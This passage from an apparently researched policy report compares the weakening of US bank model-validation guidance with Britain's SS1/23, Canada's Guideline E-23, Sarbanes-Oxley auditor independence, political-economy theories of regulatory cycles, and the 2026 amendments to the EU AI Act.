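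Some adjustment to validation is unavoidable. If a vendor updates its language model every few weeks, a validator who needs two months for each version will never catch up, and a bank may do better with continuous automated tests. But rapid change can justify less independence as easily as more. A bank could argue that its agent changes too fast for outsiders to follow and leave the testing to the team that runs it. That team has the most to lose from a bad result, and test results go out of date soonest for the systems that change fastest.

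The framework is more concrete than the April guidance about stopping a system. Morrison Foerster describes two kinds of human control, in which a person either approves each action beforehand or watches the system with the "authority and practical ability to intervene". A bank may also give named people the power to approve a system at important stages, and may specify when it would suspend one. These ideas come close to what the 2011 guidance meant by influence. A person who can halt an agent after launch still isn't a substitute for a validator who can prevent the launch, particularly if the agent makes thousands of payments an hour.

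The framework is advice to examiners. It sets no expectations for banks and contains no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). It also advises examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Formally, it is even weaker than the 2026 guidance, which is addressed to banks. In practice, it may have more influence than its formal status suggests, because banks typically comply closely with such documents, as Schroeder notes. Banks that know which sixteen subjects their examiners will raise also have a reason to prepare answers.

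The framework gives an examiner good questions to ask about an agent that approves car loans, such as who can suspend it and how much a failure could cost. If the answers are poor, how far the examiner can go depends on the limits on supervisory criticism. In October 2026, Elizabeth Warren asked regulators to lift those limits, citing the risks from AI. The OCC's limits took effect on 2 November, two days before the framework appeared. If nobody has tested the agent, the examiner faces the same obstacle as with an unvalidated car-loan model, and the bank can generally keep the agent running.

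## Comparison cases: bank model rules in Britain and Canada, and US audit law after Enron

While US regulators were shortening their model-risk guidance, regulators in Britain and Canada were extending theirs to AI. All three countries regulate banks' use of models through similar guidance, so comparing them helps to show whether such guidance weakens wherever it is used. The second comparison stays within the US but looks at a statute rather than guidance. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress passed a law requiring company auditors to be independent and created a body to enforce it.

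### Britain's SS1/23

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its supervisory statement SS1/23 on 17 May 2023, and it took effect a year later. Like the US guidance, it sets out expectations rather than binding rules.

The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), the text of SS1/23, is stricter on independence than either US version. Validators should take no part in developing a model and have no stake in its approval, and the PRA expects banks to show this through separate reporting lines. US regulators treated separate reporting lines as only one way to prevent bias.

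The PRA also expects each bank to make a named senior manager accountable for model risk. British regulators can fine or ban that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent rule breaches in their area. Banks told the PRA that the chief risk officer was the most likely choice. *PS6/23* (2023), the PRA's reply to their comments, allows a bank to name more than one manager. These managers can delegate tasks but not accountability. The 2026 US guidance has no equivalent.

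The British definition of a model includes methods whose output is not a number. The PRA wanted the definition to cover AI that recommends products to customers. The PRA also told banks to consider applying the principles to complex rule-based systems, such as anti-money-laundering software. US regulators have since excluded systems that follow fixed rules from their guidance.

But SS1/23 does not require banks to review each model every year. Banks choose the interval according to the model's risk. Once a year they also assess their whole approach to model risk, but the PRA sees that assessment only if it asks. When US regulators dropped the annual review in 2026, they moved to the British position, so that cut looks more like a correction than a weakening.

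The PRA made its main concessions before SS1/23 took effect. It had proposed to cover all banks, but the final version covered only those with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The PRA promised to address the other banks later, but in April 2026 the scope was still the same. It also deleted three clauses on how banks should escalate exceptions, because respondents objected that restricting a model is not always appropriate, and left banks to design that process themselves.

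Six days after the US replacement, the PRA amended SS1/23 in its *LIAF01/26* (2026). Banks with approved capital models must now judge their stress-test models by SS1/23 instead of an older text. The PRA said this removed a duplicate requirement, while Lagan argues in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* that it closed a gap and held those models to a higher standard. The PRA also wrote that banks do not have to meet SS1/23 to get a capital model approved. That rules out one possible sanction, though newly approved banks already had 12 months to comply. The *SS1/23* entry in the PRA's online rulebook showed the statement still in place in August 2026.

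### How the PRA applies it to AI

In October 2025 the PRA discussed AI with risk chiefs from 21 firms (PRA, 2025). Its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), describe firms whose policies rated every AI model at least medium in complexity but whose inventories listed some as low. A low rating generally means less testing, so the mistake weakens validation without anyone deciding to weaken it.

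The PRA also warned about software that estimates how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. These estimates can mislead when inputs are correlated. In a car-loan model, for example, income and job title tend to go together, so the software may attribute to job title an effect that comes from income. A validator who trusted the estimate could approve the model for the wrong reason. The PRA added that checking a self-adjusting model every six months may not be often enough, and suggested that firms prepare fallback models and, in extreme cases, kill switches.

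Banks also have doubts about traditional validation. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants predicted that it would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread, because nobody can fully trace how such systems turn inputs into outputs. They wanted more testing and monitoring of results. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, also questioned human approval as a safeguard and put more weight on overall accountability. The wording of SS1/23 could therefore stay the same while validators examine models less closely than its drafters intended.

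### Canada's Guideline E-23

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) first issued its model-risk guideline in 2017, for deposit-taking institutions. It published a new version on 11 September 2025 that will take effect on 1 May 2027, according to Blakes' *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management and AI Use*. The new version will cover every federally regulated financial institution, including insurers.

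OSFI's *Guideline E-23* explicitly counts AI methods as models. Companies asked for a narrower definition, but Munipalle replied for OSFI, in a letter on the guideline, that it had left the definition "intentionally broad". Institutions can still exempt models with negligible risk.

The guideline is looser than SS1/23 on independence and responsibility. Reviewers must be independent of a model's developers, but OSFI does not specify separate reporting lines. It makes senior management responsible as a group. An institution may approve a model with known weaknesses if safeguards compensate for them, or if the "model stakeholder group" justifies using it. OSFI counts the model's developers and users as stakeholders, which at JPMorgan in 2012 would have included the traders who wanted the new risk model.

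OSFI has not narrowed the guideline since publishing it, but it did delay the start by 22 months. Mondaq's *Modernizing Financial Risk Management* reported that the draft was to take effect in July 2025. The delay looks more like ordinary preparation than rollback, because the earlier date was only in a draft and insurers new to the guideline needed time to list their models.

The 2027 date apparently still stood in July 2026, when Friesen's *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (2026) said that banks and insurers had less than a year left. In October, OSFI called for stronger governance, controls and testing as AI advances, according to The Canadian Press's *OSFI says geopolitical, economic and AI risks have intensified for financial system* (2026).

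### Why they extended their rules while the US cut back

The countries' starting points explain some of the difference. Britain had previously set expectations only for selected types of model, and Canada only for deposit-takers, so both were extending their coverage, while the US was cutting back a text that already covered almost every bank and model. Britain also left out most small banks from the start, so it had fewer of the complaints that led to relief for community banks in the US. The legal form of the rules can't explain the difference, since none of the three texts has the force of a statute.

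Procedure probably mattered too. The PRA and OSFI consulted publicly and published replies to the comments. The Federal Reserve never sent its 2011 guidance to Congress, which gave opponents a legal argument unrelated to its merits.

British regulators face political pressure both to promote innovation and growth and to do more about AI's risks. In January 2026 ministers asked them for a plan to support safe AI innovation and for yearly reports on how regulation had helped growth, according to the reply by Breeden and Woods (2026). The same month, a parliamentary committee published a report on whether regulators were doing enough about the risks (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected the committee's charge of a "wait and see" approach in her *Response to TSC inquiry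 report on AI in financial services* (2026). In Washington, the committee chairman and the bank lobby both wanted less oversight.

British banks also support SS1/23, at least when speaking to the Bank of England. Several participants in the Bank's roundtables called the statement pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. US bank lobbyists had likewise cited the 2011 guidance as a reason not to add such rules before they sought its repeal.

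The most serious problem with the comparison is that the British and Canadian rules are so new. SS1/23 has been in force for about two and a half years, and Guideline E-23 has not yet taken effect. When the US guidance was as old as SS1/23 is now, in late 2013, regulators were still making it more important through stress tests. The GAO's opinion came six years later, and the replacement more than twelve years later. Britain and Canada may be resisting the pressures that weakened the US guidance, or they may be at an earlier point in the same cycle.

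### Auditor independence in a statute

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is old enough to be a better test of whether oversight rules weaken over time. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen risked losing both sums if it challenged Enron's accounts. Congress passed the act in July 2002 with three votes against in the House and none in the Senate.

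The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bans audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The partner in charge must hand over each client after five years, and a committee of independent directors, not the managers, hires the auditor. These rules apply the principle behind independent model validation to auditors.

Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. It inspects the largest firms every year and the rest at least every three years. Listed companies pay for it through a levy, so its funding does not depend on an annual vote in Congress. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, appoints its members and approves its budget.

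The most disputed duty is in section 404, which requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. An outside auditor must then examine those controls. Critics thought this audit was far too expensive for small companies.

The SEC repeatedly delayed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's requirement for an outside audit of internal controls for companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands. Congress permanently exempted those companies in 2010, in the law that tightened bank regulation after the financial crisis. The JOBS Act of 2012 exempted companies with under $1 billion in annual revenue for up to five years after they list their shares. In 2020 the SEC exempted many companies with under $100 million in annual revenue, even if their publicly held shares were worth up to $700 million. None of these changes altered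 the audit for companies still covered.

### Whether the exempted audits were worth their cost

Early evidence supported the critics. Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) compared companies just above and below the $75 million line in 2004, the first year of the audits. Compliance roughly doubled audit fees. Companies reported their earnings more cautiously, but on balance the market value of small companies fell.

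In 2007 the PCAOB let auditors concentrate on the controls most likely to fail, which made the audits cheaper. A 2025 GAO review found that audit fees typically rose by about 13 percent when a company lost its exemption.

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, studied small exempt companies from 2007 to 2014. They estimated that the exemption saved $388 million in audit fees. But some companies failed to report weak controls, and the researchers estimated that not fixing them lowered later earnings by $719 million. They also estimated that $935 million of declines in market value were delayed. This amount shouldn't be added to the lost earnings, because shareholders who sold before the declines gained what later buyers lost.

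By this estimate, the exemption cost nearly twice what it saved. The earnings figure is less certain than the savings figure, because badly run companies might have earned less even with an auditor's warning. The savings figure leaves out managers' time. Still, the exemption for the smallest companies looks more like erosion after 2007 than it did in 2004. There is less evidence on the companies exempted in 2012 and 2020.

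### The overseer under pressure

The PCAOB has gained some powers since 2002. In 2010 Congress gave it authority over the auditors of brokers, and a 2020 law helped it gain access to audit firms in China. But its inspectors reported that 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39 percent in 2024, lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion, though they deliberately pick risky audits.

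Its independence from politics is weaker. In 2010 the Supreme Court left the board in place but ruled that the SEC could remove its members at will. After each of the last three changes of president, the new SEC chair has replaced most of the board.

In May 2025 the House voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate parliamentarian advised that the provision did not belong in such a bill and so would need 60 votes instead of a simple majority, and senators dropped it. The SEC then used its existing powers over the board. SEC chairman Paul Atkins asked PCAOB chair Erica Williams to resign, and she left in July. The SEC approved a 2026 budget for the board of about $362 million, 9 percent less than the year before, and in January 2026 it named a new chair and three other new members. The board itself had postponed a new standard on audit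 firms' quality control by a year.

### Scoring the three cases

| Dimension | SS1/23 | Guideline E-23 | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Banks with approved capital models; AI included. Unchanged since adoption | All federal financial institutions; AI included. Wider than in 2017 | Listed companies and their auditors; many small and new companies now escape the controls audit. Weaker |
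| What is tested and how often | All models, at intervals set by risk; stress-test models added in 2026. Slightly stronger | Models with more than negligible risk, at intervals set by risk. Not yet in force | Accounts every year, and controls every year where still required. Narrower in focus since 2007 |
| Who tests | Validators with separate reporting lines. Unchanged | Reviewers independent of developers. Not yet in force | An outside firm barred from much consulting for the client. Largely unchanged |
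| Who can stop use | The bank's approvers, on validators' advice. Softened before adoption | The institution's approvers, despite known weaknesses if justified. Not yet in force | An auditor can refuse to approve the accounts. Unchanged |
| What follows from non-compliance | Pressure from supervisors; a named manager is accountable. Unchanged | Pressure from supervisors; no named manager. Not yet in force | Fines and bans, from an overseer with less money. Unchanged in law |

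The US audit statute seems to have protected the principle of independence better than the bank guidance did. Three agencies could replace the guidance in a day, whereas abolishing the PCAOB required votes in both houses of Congress. The statute protected coverage less well, and Congress and the SEC cut it three times. It gave the PCAOB's leaders almost no protection.

This is a weak inference, because the audit case differs from the bank case in more than its legal form. The PCAOB has its own funding. Large accounting firms also earn fees from the audits the law requires, while bank validators are only a cost to the banks that employ them. Any of these differences could explain why auditor independence lasted, and one case isn't enough to separate their effects. A statutory testing duty with neither dedicated funding nor an industry paid to carry it out would better show what the statute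 contributes.

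## Political economy explanations of why rules weaken between crises

Economists and political scientists have several explanations for the regulatory cycle, in which rules tighten after a crisis and loosen during the following boom. Each relies on a different mechanism, so the history of the bank guidance can count against some of them. Two especially useful facts are that regulators replaced the guidance in 2026 and not in 2018, although Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress in both years, and that some of the banks' own model-risk chiefs opposed repeal.

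### Concentrated costs

Suppose a safety rule costs five firms $20 million each and benefits 100 million people by $2 each. The benefits come to $200 million and the costs to $100 million, so the rule is worth having. Now suppose a $5 million lobbying campaign would raise the chance of repeal by 50 percentage points. A single firm could expect to save $10 million, so it would pay for the whole campaign even if the other four contributed nothing. A citizen who spent an hour writing to Congress would be defending only $2 and would hardly change the odds, so only the firms lobby.

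The economist Mancur Olson set out this logic in 1965. George Stigler added in 1971 that industries often want regulation, such as rules that keep out competitors, and that politicians supply it in return for votes and money. Sam Peltzman argued in 1976 that politicians balance the interests of producers and consumers, so an industry rarely gets everything it wants. He expected regulators to lean toward producers in recessions and toward consumers in expansions, which is roughly the reverse of the regulatory cycle.

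The bank guidance grew stricter and broader from 2000 to 2017. If only the stakes mattered, a rule of this kind would be weak from the start and stay weak. Concentrated costs can explain why banks always had a reason to lobby against the guidance, but not when they succeeded.

### Fading attention and ageing agencies

Anthony Downs proposed in 1972 that the public becomes alarmed when it discovers a problem, then loses interest as it realizes what a solution would cost. The law professor John Coffee called a similar pattern in finance the "Regulatory Sine Curve". According to *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012), a politician wins a reform after a crash, regulators implement it half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and the legislature eventually cuts it back. Even groups that normally speak for investors may side with the industry,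 because limits on risk can reduce lending and employment.

Coffee (2018) wrote that US regulation had moved almost entirely toward looser rules since the JOBS Act of 2012, which came only four years after the crash. The bank model-risk guidance did not follow this pattern. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, and banks complained that examiners enforced it too strictly. If Coffee's pattern applies to the guidance, the guidance skipped the middle stages.

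Marver Bernstein argued in 1955 that regulatory agencies start out vigorous, lose their political support, settle into routine and end up protecting the industry they oversee. If agencies weaken with age in this way, old ones should be lenient. But the OCC dates from 1863 and the Federal Reserve from 1913, and they issued their most demanding model guidance in 2011. Bernstein's theory might fit individual programs better than whole agencies, though its effects would then be hard to distinguish from those of fading attention.

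### Booms that make risk look low

Gerding (2013) argues in *Law, Bubbles, and Financial Regulation* that bubbles weaken regulation as the risk of a crisis rises, and that weaker regulation then feeds the bubble. In *The Next Epidemic*, Gerding (2006) found that stock market bubbles almost always coincide with waves of securities fraud. If both claims are right, support for oversight is lowest when there are the most problems to catch.

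This can happen even if everybody reasons correctly. Suppose people know that the yearly chance of a crisis is either 10 percent or 2 percent and think both equally likely, so their estimate is 6 percent. After 15 calm years, they should put only a 22 percent probability on the 10 percent chance, and their estimate falls to 3.7 percent. A rule that was worth its cost at 6 percent may no longer seem so. If a crisis then occurs, their estimate rises to 6.7 percent and the rule looks worthwhile again, even though the true risk has stayed the same throughout.

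On this account, rules weaken because the economy is doing well, not because years have passed since the last disaster. A rule that loosened during a slump would be evidence against this account.

### Dagher's ten booms and busts

The best-known attempt to document the cycle is *Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher, 2018), by an economist then at the International Monetary Fund. It covers ten financial booms that ended in crashes, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the Spanish housing bust of 2008. Dagher began with a well-known list of the ten biggest bubbles in history. He removed the Dutch tulip mania, a French bubble much like the South Sea one, and a sovereign debt crisis. He then split up the housing booms of the 2000s and added the English crisis of 1825.

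Dagher drew on historians and economists to judge whether governments in each case had loosened laws, enforcement or supervision during the boom. They had in almost every case, and in most they also subsidized credit. After the crash, voters usually removed the party in power and its successors tightened the rules. Sweden in the early 1990s fits this pattern least well. It deregulated its banks quickly and had a crisis, but its supervision did not weaken during the boom, which Dagher attributes to good government and low corruption.

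One of his cases is Britain's Bubble Act, which made it very hard to form companies with tradable shares. The South Sea Company pushed for the law in 1720 to hold back rivals for investors' money. After the crash, Parliament kept it for a century. During the next great boom, members of Parliament who had invested in the new companies defeated an attempt to enforce it more strictly. Parliament then repealed it in June 1825, at the height of the boom and a few months before a banking panic.

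Dagher studied only booms that ended in spectacular crashes, so he can't say how often governments loosen rules in booms that fade quietly. The Bubble Act, for example, survived a rush to build canals in the 1790s, which is not among his ten cases. Hindsight may also skew the evidence, since historians look harder for deregulation when a boom ended in a crash. Testing whether booms weaken rules would require a sample of booms chosen without regard to how they ended.

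The strictness of regulation is also hard to measure. The number of staff at US financial regulators fell from the early 1990s to the mid-2000s and rose after 2008, which fits the cycle. But in Ireland, spending on the regulator's staff kept rising through a boom in which the government openly promoted "light-touch" regulation, so a researcher who relied on budgets would have concluded that Irish regulation was getting stricter.

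Dagher's statistical evidence comes from World Bank surveys of bank regulation between 2001 and 2011. Countries where a banking crisis cost taxpayers more later tightened their rules more. That supports the attention theory, because an expensive crisis is harder to forget.

### Why politicians might overshoot

Changes in public mood alone could produce a regulatory cycle. *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) uses a formal model to show how elections could make the swings larger. In the model, bankers and the entrepreneurs who deposit money with them vote for either an incumbent politician or a challenger.

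The incumbent sets a cap on the share of a bank's money that can go into risky investments. Bankers always invest up to the cap, because they keep the gains while other people bear any losses beyond the bank's own capital. The best cap, K/ζ, is the one at which a recession would use up that capital exactly. K is capital as a share of the bank's assets, and ζ is the share of a risky investment that a recession would destroy. If capital is 10 percent of assets, the best cap is 50 percent when the loss would be 20 percent, and 25 percent when the loss would be 40 percent.

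Competent politicians know which loss is the true one, while incompetent politicians and voters share the same guess. Every politician cares about the country's welfare and about re-election, and a reputation for competence wins votes.

Suppose the public is optimistic and the true loss is the smaller one. An incompetent incumbent follows the public mood and sets the cap at 50 percent. A competent one knows that 50 percent is right, but voters couldn't tell her from the incompetent one if she chose it, so she raises the cap further, say to 60 percent. An incompetent politician would not copy her because he fears that the loss could be 40 percent, so voters correctly conclude from the higher cap that she is competent. But at that cap, the bank loses 12 percent of its assets in a recession, more than its capital can cover.

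In pessimistic times the same incentive leads her to set the cap too low. If the public is badly mistaken, she can stand out by choosing the right cap, without harming anyone. The overshooting also depends on voters caring about issues other than competence. If they voted on competence alone, incompetent politicians would copy any cap, however reckless, and voters could no longer use it to tell who is competent.

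In this model, public sentiment drives the cycle and politicians' wish to look competent amplifies it, so the cycle can occur without lobbyists or foolish voters. But Almasi and colleagues take the changes in sentiment as given, and the mechanism works only for rules that voters notice. It might apply to a famous banking law, but it can hardly apply to guidance on model validation, because few voters have heard of such guidance and politicians win no votes by changing it.

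### What governments do after a crisis

A larger study avoids some of the problems with Dagher's sample. Saka, Ji and De Grauwe (2020), in *Financial Policymaking After Crises*, used data on 94 countries from 1973 to 2015, with scores from 0 (fully controlled) to 1 (fully liberalized) in seven areas of financial policy. They compared the five years from the start of each crisis with the five years before it, allowing for each country's trend.

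Crises lowered the average score by about 0.03, from a typical level of 0.58. Banking crises alone lowered it by about 0.02. Governments tighten rules after crises, but by much less on average than the famous cases suggest. The tightening occurred only in democracies, which is what we would expect if voters were demanding stricter rules.

*Political Accountability during Crises* (Saka, Ji and Minaudier, 2026) also examines leaders whom term limits barred from running again. These leaders tightened the rules almost four times as much as those who could be re-elected, mostly from about three years after the crisis. They favored controls on interest rates and barriers to opening new banks, which can protect existing banks from competition, but they did not do more to improve supervision. The paper links these policies to politicians' hopes of a later career in finance. This pattern fits Stigler's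 theory that industries obtain regulation that benefits them. It also means that some post-crisis rules are favors to the industry, so repealing them should not be counted as erosion of oversight.

In *Financial Crises and Liberalization*, Saka, Campos and colleagues (2019) found that liberalization resumed within a few years of post-crisis tightening and was back at its earlier level after a decade. They did not find enough evidence of this pattern in the European Union, so the cycle may not be universal.

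In these data, bank supervision became stricter over the four decades, while governments generally intervened less in the other six areas. Model validation is part of supervision, so the global evidence for a cycle is weakest for the kind of rule that the US cut in 2026.

### A regulator's version

In July 2025, three months after the Bank Policy Institute called for repeal of the model guidance, Michael Barr, who had led the review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, argued that financial regulation weakens between crises. *Booms and Busts and the Regulatory Cycle* (Barr, 2025) points to the Great Depression, the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and the financial crisis of 2008. Barr counted a failure to keep up with changes in finance as weakening, so his account includes drift as well as rollback. In the 1920s, for example, banks moved into property lending and securities while their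 capital requirements stayed the same.

Barr blamed the weakening of rules between crises on short memories, lobbying that works better once the last crisis is distant, and innovation that outpaces regulators. He asked policymakers to resist pressure to loosen rules in good times, though he accepted that some rules become obsolete. An explanation with this many causes is probably realistic but hard to refute. Barr also had a stake in the argument, because his colleagues were starting to reverse policies he had supported.

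His examples have the same weakness as Dagher's, because all three ended in disaster. The savings and loan example also fits the cycle badly, because optimism about a boom can't fully explain loosening rules for failing firms. Congress and the states loosened the rules partly in the hope that the many savings and loan associations already in trouble would grow their way out of it. The cleanup eventually cost $160 billion.

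Barr has better evidence that weak rules do harm. During the Depression, states with higher capital requirements had fewer bank failures. Because this comparison is between states that went through the same bust, it doesn't depend on picking out the worst crises, but it doesn't show that booms cause rules to weaken.

### Rival explanations

Rules may weaken between crises because regulators write them in a hurry after a crisis, then learn which ones are useless and remove them. Romano, in *Dodd-Frank’s Regulatory Morass*, traces the high cost of carrying out the 2010 banking law to its political origins, which would justify many later cuts. McDonnell, in *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles*, argues that regulation ought to loosen after crises and tighten during booms. James (2022), in *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, compared US banking with asset management from 2008 to 2018 and attributed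 the strictness of the reforms to regulators' ideas and their concern for their reputations. If learning drives the cuts, regulators should cut duties that had revealed no problems, be able to point to the evidence, and sometimes tighten rules in good times because of what they have learned.

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in 1987 that government grows in each crisis and then shrinks only part of the way back, a pattern called the ratchet effect. The right comparison for the bank guidance is between the 2026 text and the 2000 bulletin. The newer text comes from all three agencies and covers effective challenge in more detail, but it leaves out most small banks and is less strict about using models before validation. The ratchet therefore held only partly in the wording. It has held better in practice, since the largest banks still employ far more validators than before 2008.

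Another possibility is that elections determine when rules weaken, and the economic cycle matters little. In 2012 the Republican candidate, Mitt Romney, promised to repeal the 2010 banking law. Had he won, the main rollback might have begun four years after the crisis instead of ten, and it would have looked like evidence that memories of a crisis fade very quickly. However, both parties have deregulated in good times. One Democratic president signed the 1999 and 2000 laws that loosened bank and derivatives regulation, and another signed the JOBS Act.

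The political scientist Eric Patashnik asked in 2008 why some reforms last after the politicians who passed them have moved on. Like Hacker, he credited the supporters and investments that a reform creates. By that reasoning, a reform with well-organized beneficiaries should survive even a boom and a hostile government.

### The explanations and the bank guidance

| Explanation | Replacement in 2026 and not in 2018 | Opposition from model-risk staff |
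|---|---|---|
| Concentrated costs | Only if the guidance became more costly after 2018 | Yes, if staff count as a small group with much to lose |
| Fading attention | Partly, but Silicon Valley Bank failed in between | No prediction |
| Ageing agencies | No | No prediction |
| Booms | No, since a long expansion was under way in 2018 | No prediction |
| Politicians showing competence | No, since voters ignore the guidance | No prediction |
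| Learning | Partly, since regulators had more experience by 2026 | No, since the people who knew the guidance best should have welcomed the cuts |
| Ratchet | No prediction about timing | No prediction |
| Elections | No, since the same party held power in both years | No prediction |
| Supporters | No, since it predicts that the guidance would survive | Yes |

No explanation accounts for both facts on its own. Elections come close to explaining the timing if what matters is who runs the agencies. When the FDIC adopted the guidance in June 2017, its chairman was still an Obama appointee. But from mid-2018 until January 2021, officials whom President Trump had chosen led all three agencies and left the model guidance in place. A friendly government was therefore probably necessary for repeal but not sufficient.

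The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 doesn't fit the attention theory well, because a new failure should have protected the guidance for some years. Dagher's finding about taxpayers' costs may explain why it didn't. The deposit insurance fund, which banks pay for, covered the losses, so voters had less reason to stay angry. Critics could also use the failure to argue that examiners had been looking at the wrong things.

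The concentrated-costs explanation fits the timing if the guidance became more burdensome after 2018, and the bank lobby's behavior suggests that it did. The Bank Policy Institute petitioned in 2018 to limit how examiners used guidance in general, but called for repeal of the model guidance only in 2025, when it was also complaining about delays to AI tools. Banks may have had more valuable things to ask for in 2018, when Congress was raising the size threshold for its strictest rules. By 2025 they also had the GAO's opinion to support their case. But the complaint about AI doesn't explain everything the regulators cut. Leaving generative AI out of the guidance would have addressed much of that complaint, yet the regulators also dropped the annual review for conventional models.

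The learning theory does not easily explain the same cuts, because the regulators never named a duty that had proved useless. The opposition of model-risk staff, though partly self-interested, also suggests that the specialists did not demand the repeal.

Patashnik's theory best explains their opposition, but it wrongly predicts that they would win. The theory would fit the outcome if it added that supporters need money and a voice of their own, which validators lacked because they were bank employees. Consulting firms were independent of any one bank, but they could earn fees as easily by helping banks adapt to a new text as by helping them comply with the old one.

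The most plausible account is that banks always had a reason to lobby against the rules, the cost of complying rose with AI, officials were sympathetic, and the rules' supporters could not fight back. This account was put together after the event, so it needs to be tested against new events. Elections would deserve more weight if a later administration restored the annual review without a bank failure, while the attention theory would look stronger if the review came back only after a failure that cost taxpayers money.

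## The EU AI Act and the effort to postpone and simplify it

The EU's AI Act should be harder to weaken than the US bank guidance, because it is a regulation that binds 27 countries and only the EU's legislators can amend it. They amended it in July 2026, less than two years after it entered into force and before its largest set of testing duties began to apply.

### Two sets of evaluation duties

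One set of rules covers "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems count as high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants or scoring people for credit. Others are safety parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security.

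Providers mostly assess their own systems. According to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), biometric systems such as face recognition are currently the only listed use that can involve an outside assessment body. Makers of regulated products follow existing product law, which sometimes requires an outside body but may let them avoid one if they apply official technical standards.

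A bank that built an AI system to score car-loan applicants would therefore check its own work, and the Act does not require the checkers to be independent of the developers. The Act is less strict on this point than the 2011 guidance was, but it is binding and is meant to protect the applicants as well as the bank.

The other set covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. Providers must evaluate these models, protect them from theft, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents. The risks include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until August 2026, as Soares (2026)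 explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Outside evaluators in the Code of Practice

The Act requires companies to evaluate these models but doesn't require outside evaluation. The expectation of outside evaluation comes from Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary document written by independent experts. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show compliance some other way.

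Signatories must have qualified, independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). They must give these evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. Testing that version shows what users could do if they got around the restrictions.

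The Code lets a company skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply. This avoids repeated testing of minor updates, but a new model can resemble an old one on standard tests and still have a dangerous ability that those tests don't measure. The second is when the company cannot find qualified outside evaluators after reasonable efforts. Few organizations can do this work, and a company that offered poor terms might find none of them willing.

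Like bank validators, the Code's evaluators are independent, but they have less influence. The company appoints them and decides whether to release the model. According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*, the first draft of the Code asked for independent expert testing before deployment and named the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, as one possible tester.

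### The case for delay

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. On 19 November the Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It argued mainly that technical standards were missing.

The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, for example, but leaves European standards bodies to work out how companies should test accuracy. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the law. Without a standard, the maker of a hiring tool would have to decide how many errors are too many, and risk a fine if a regulator disagreed.

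Many national authorities were late too. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight countries had told the Commission which office would serve as their contact point (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Governments were citing their own lateness as a reason to postpone companies' duties, which somewhat weakens the case for delay. But companies would still have had to comply without knowing who would supervise them.

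### What the legislators changed

The Commission wanted to delay the high-risk rules by up to 16 months and start them once it had confirmed the standards were ready, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026). The EU's data protection authorities supported simpler rules but asked for stronger safeguards, Mondaq reported. More than 100 civil society groups had opposed the wider package of digital reforms before the Commission published it.

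National governments also resisted parts of the plan. In *EU27 propose new amendments to Omnibus on AI*, Stieffatre reported that they were moving toward a stricter text than the Commission's. Negotiators restored the duty for providers to register systems they had judged not to be high-risk, according to MLex's *EU governments, lawmakers have agreed on less controversial AI law changes* (2026). Talks stalled in April over products that have their own safety laws, but Parliament and the governments reached a deal in early May. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties were due to start.

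| Outcome | Provision | Original Act | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed | High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Delayed | High-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Delayed | Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | By 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |
| Delayed | National "sandboxes" for supervised testing | By 2 August 2026 | By 2 August 2027 |
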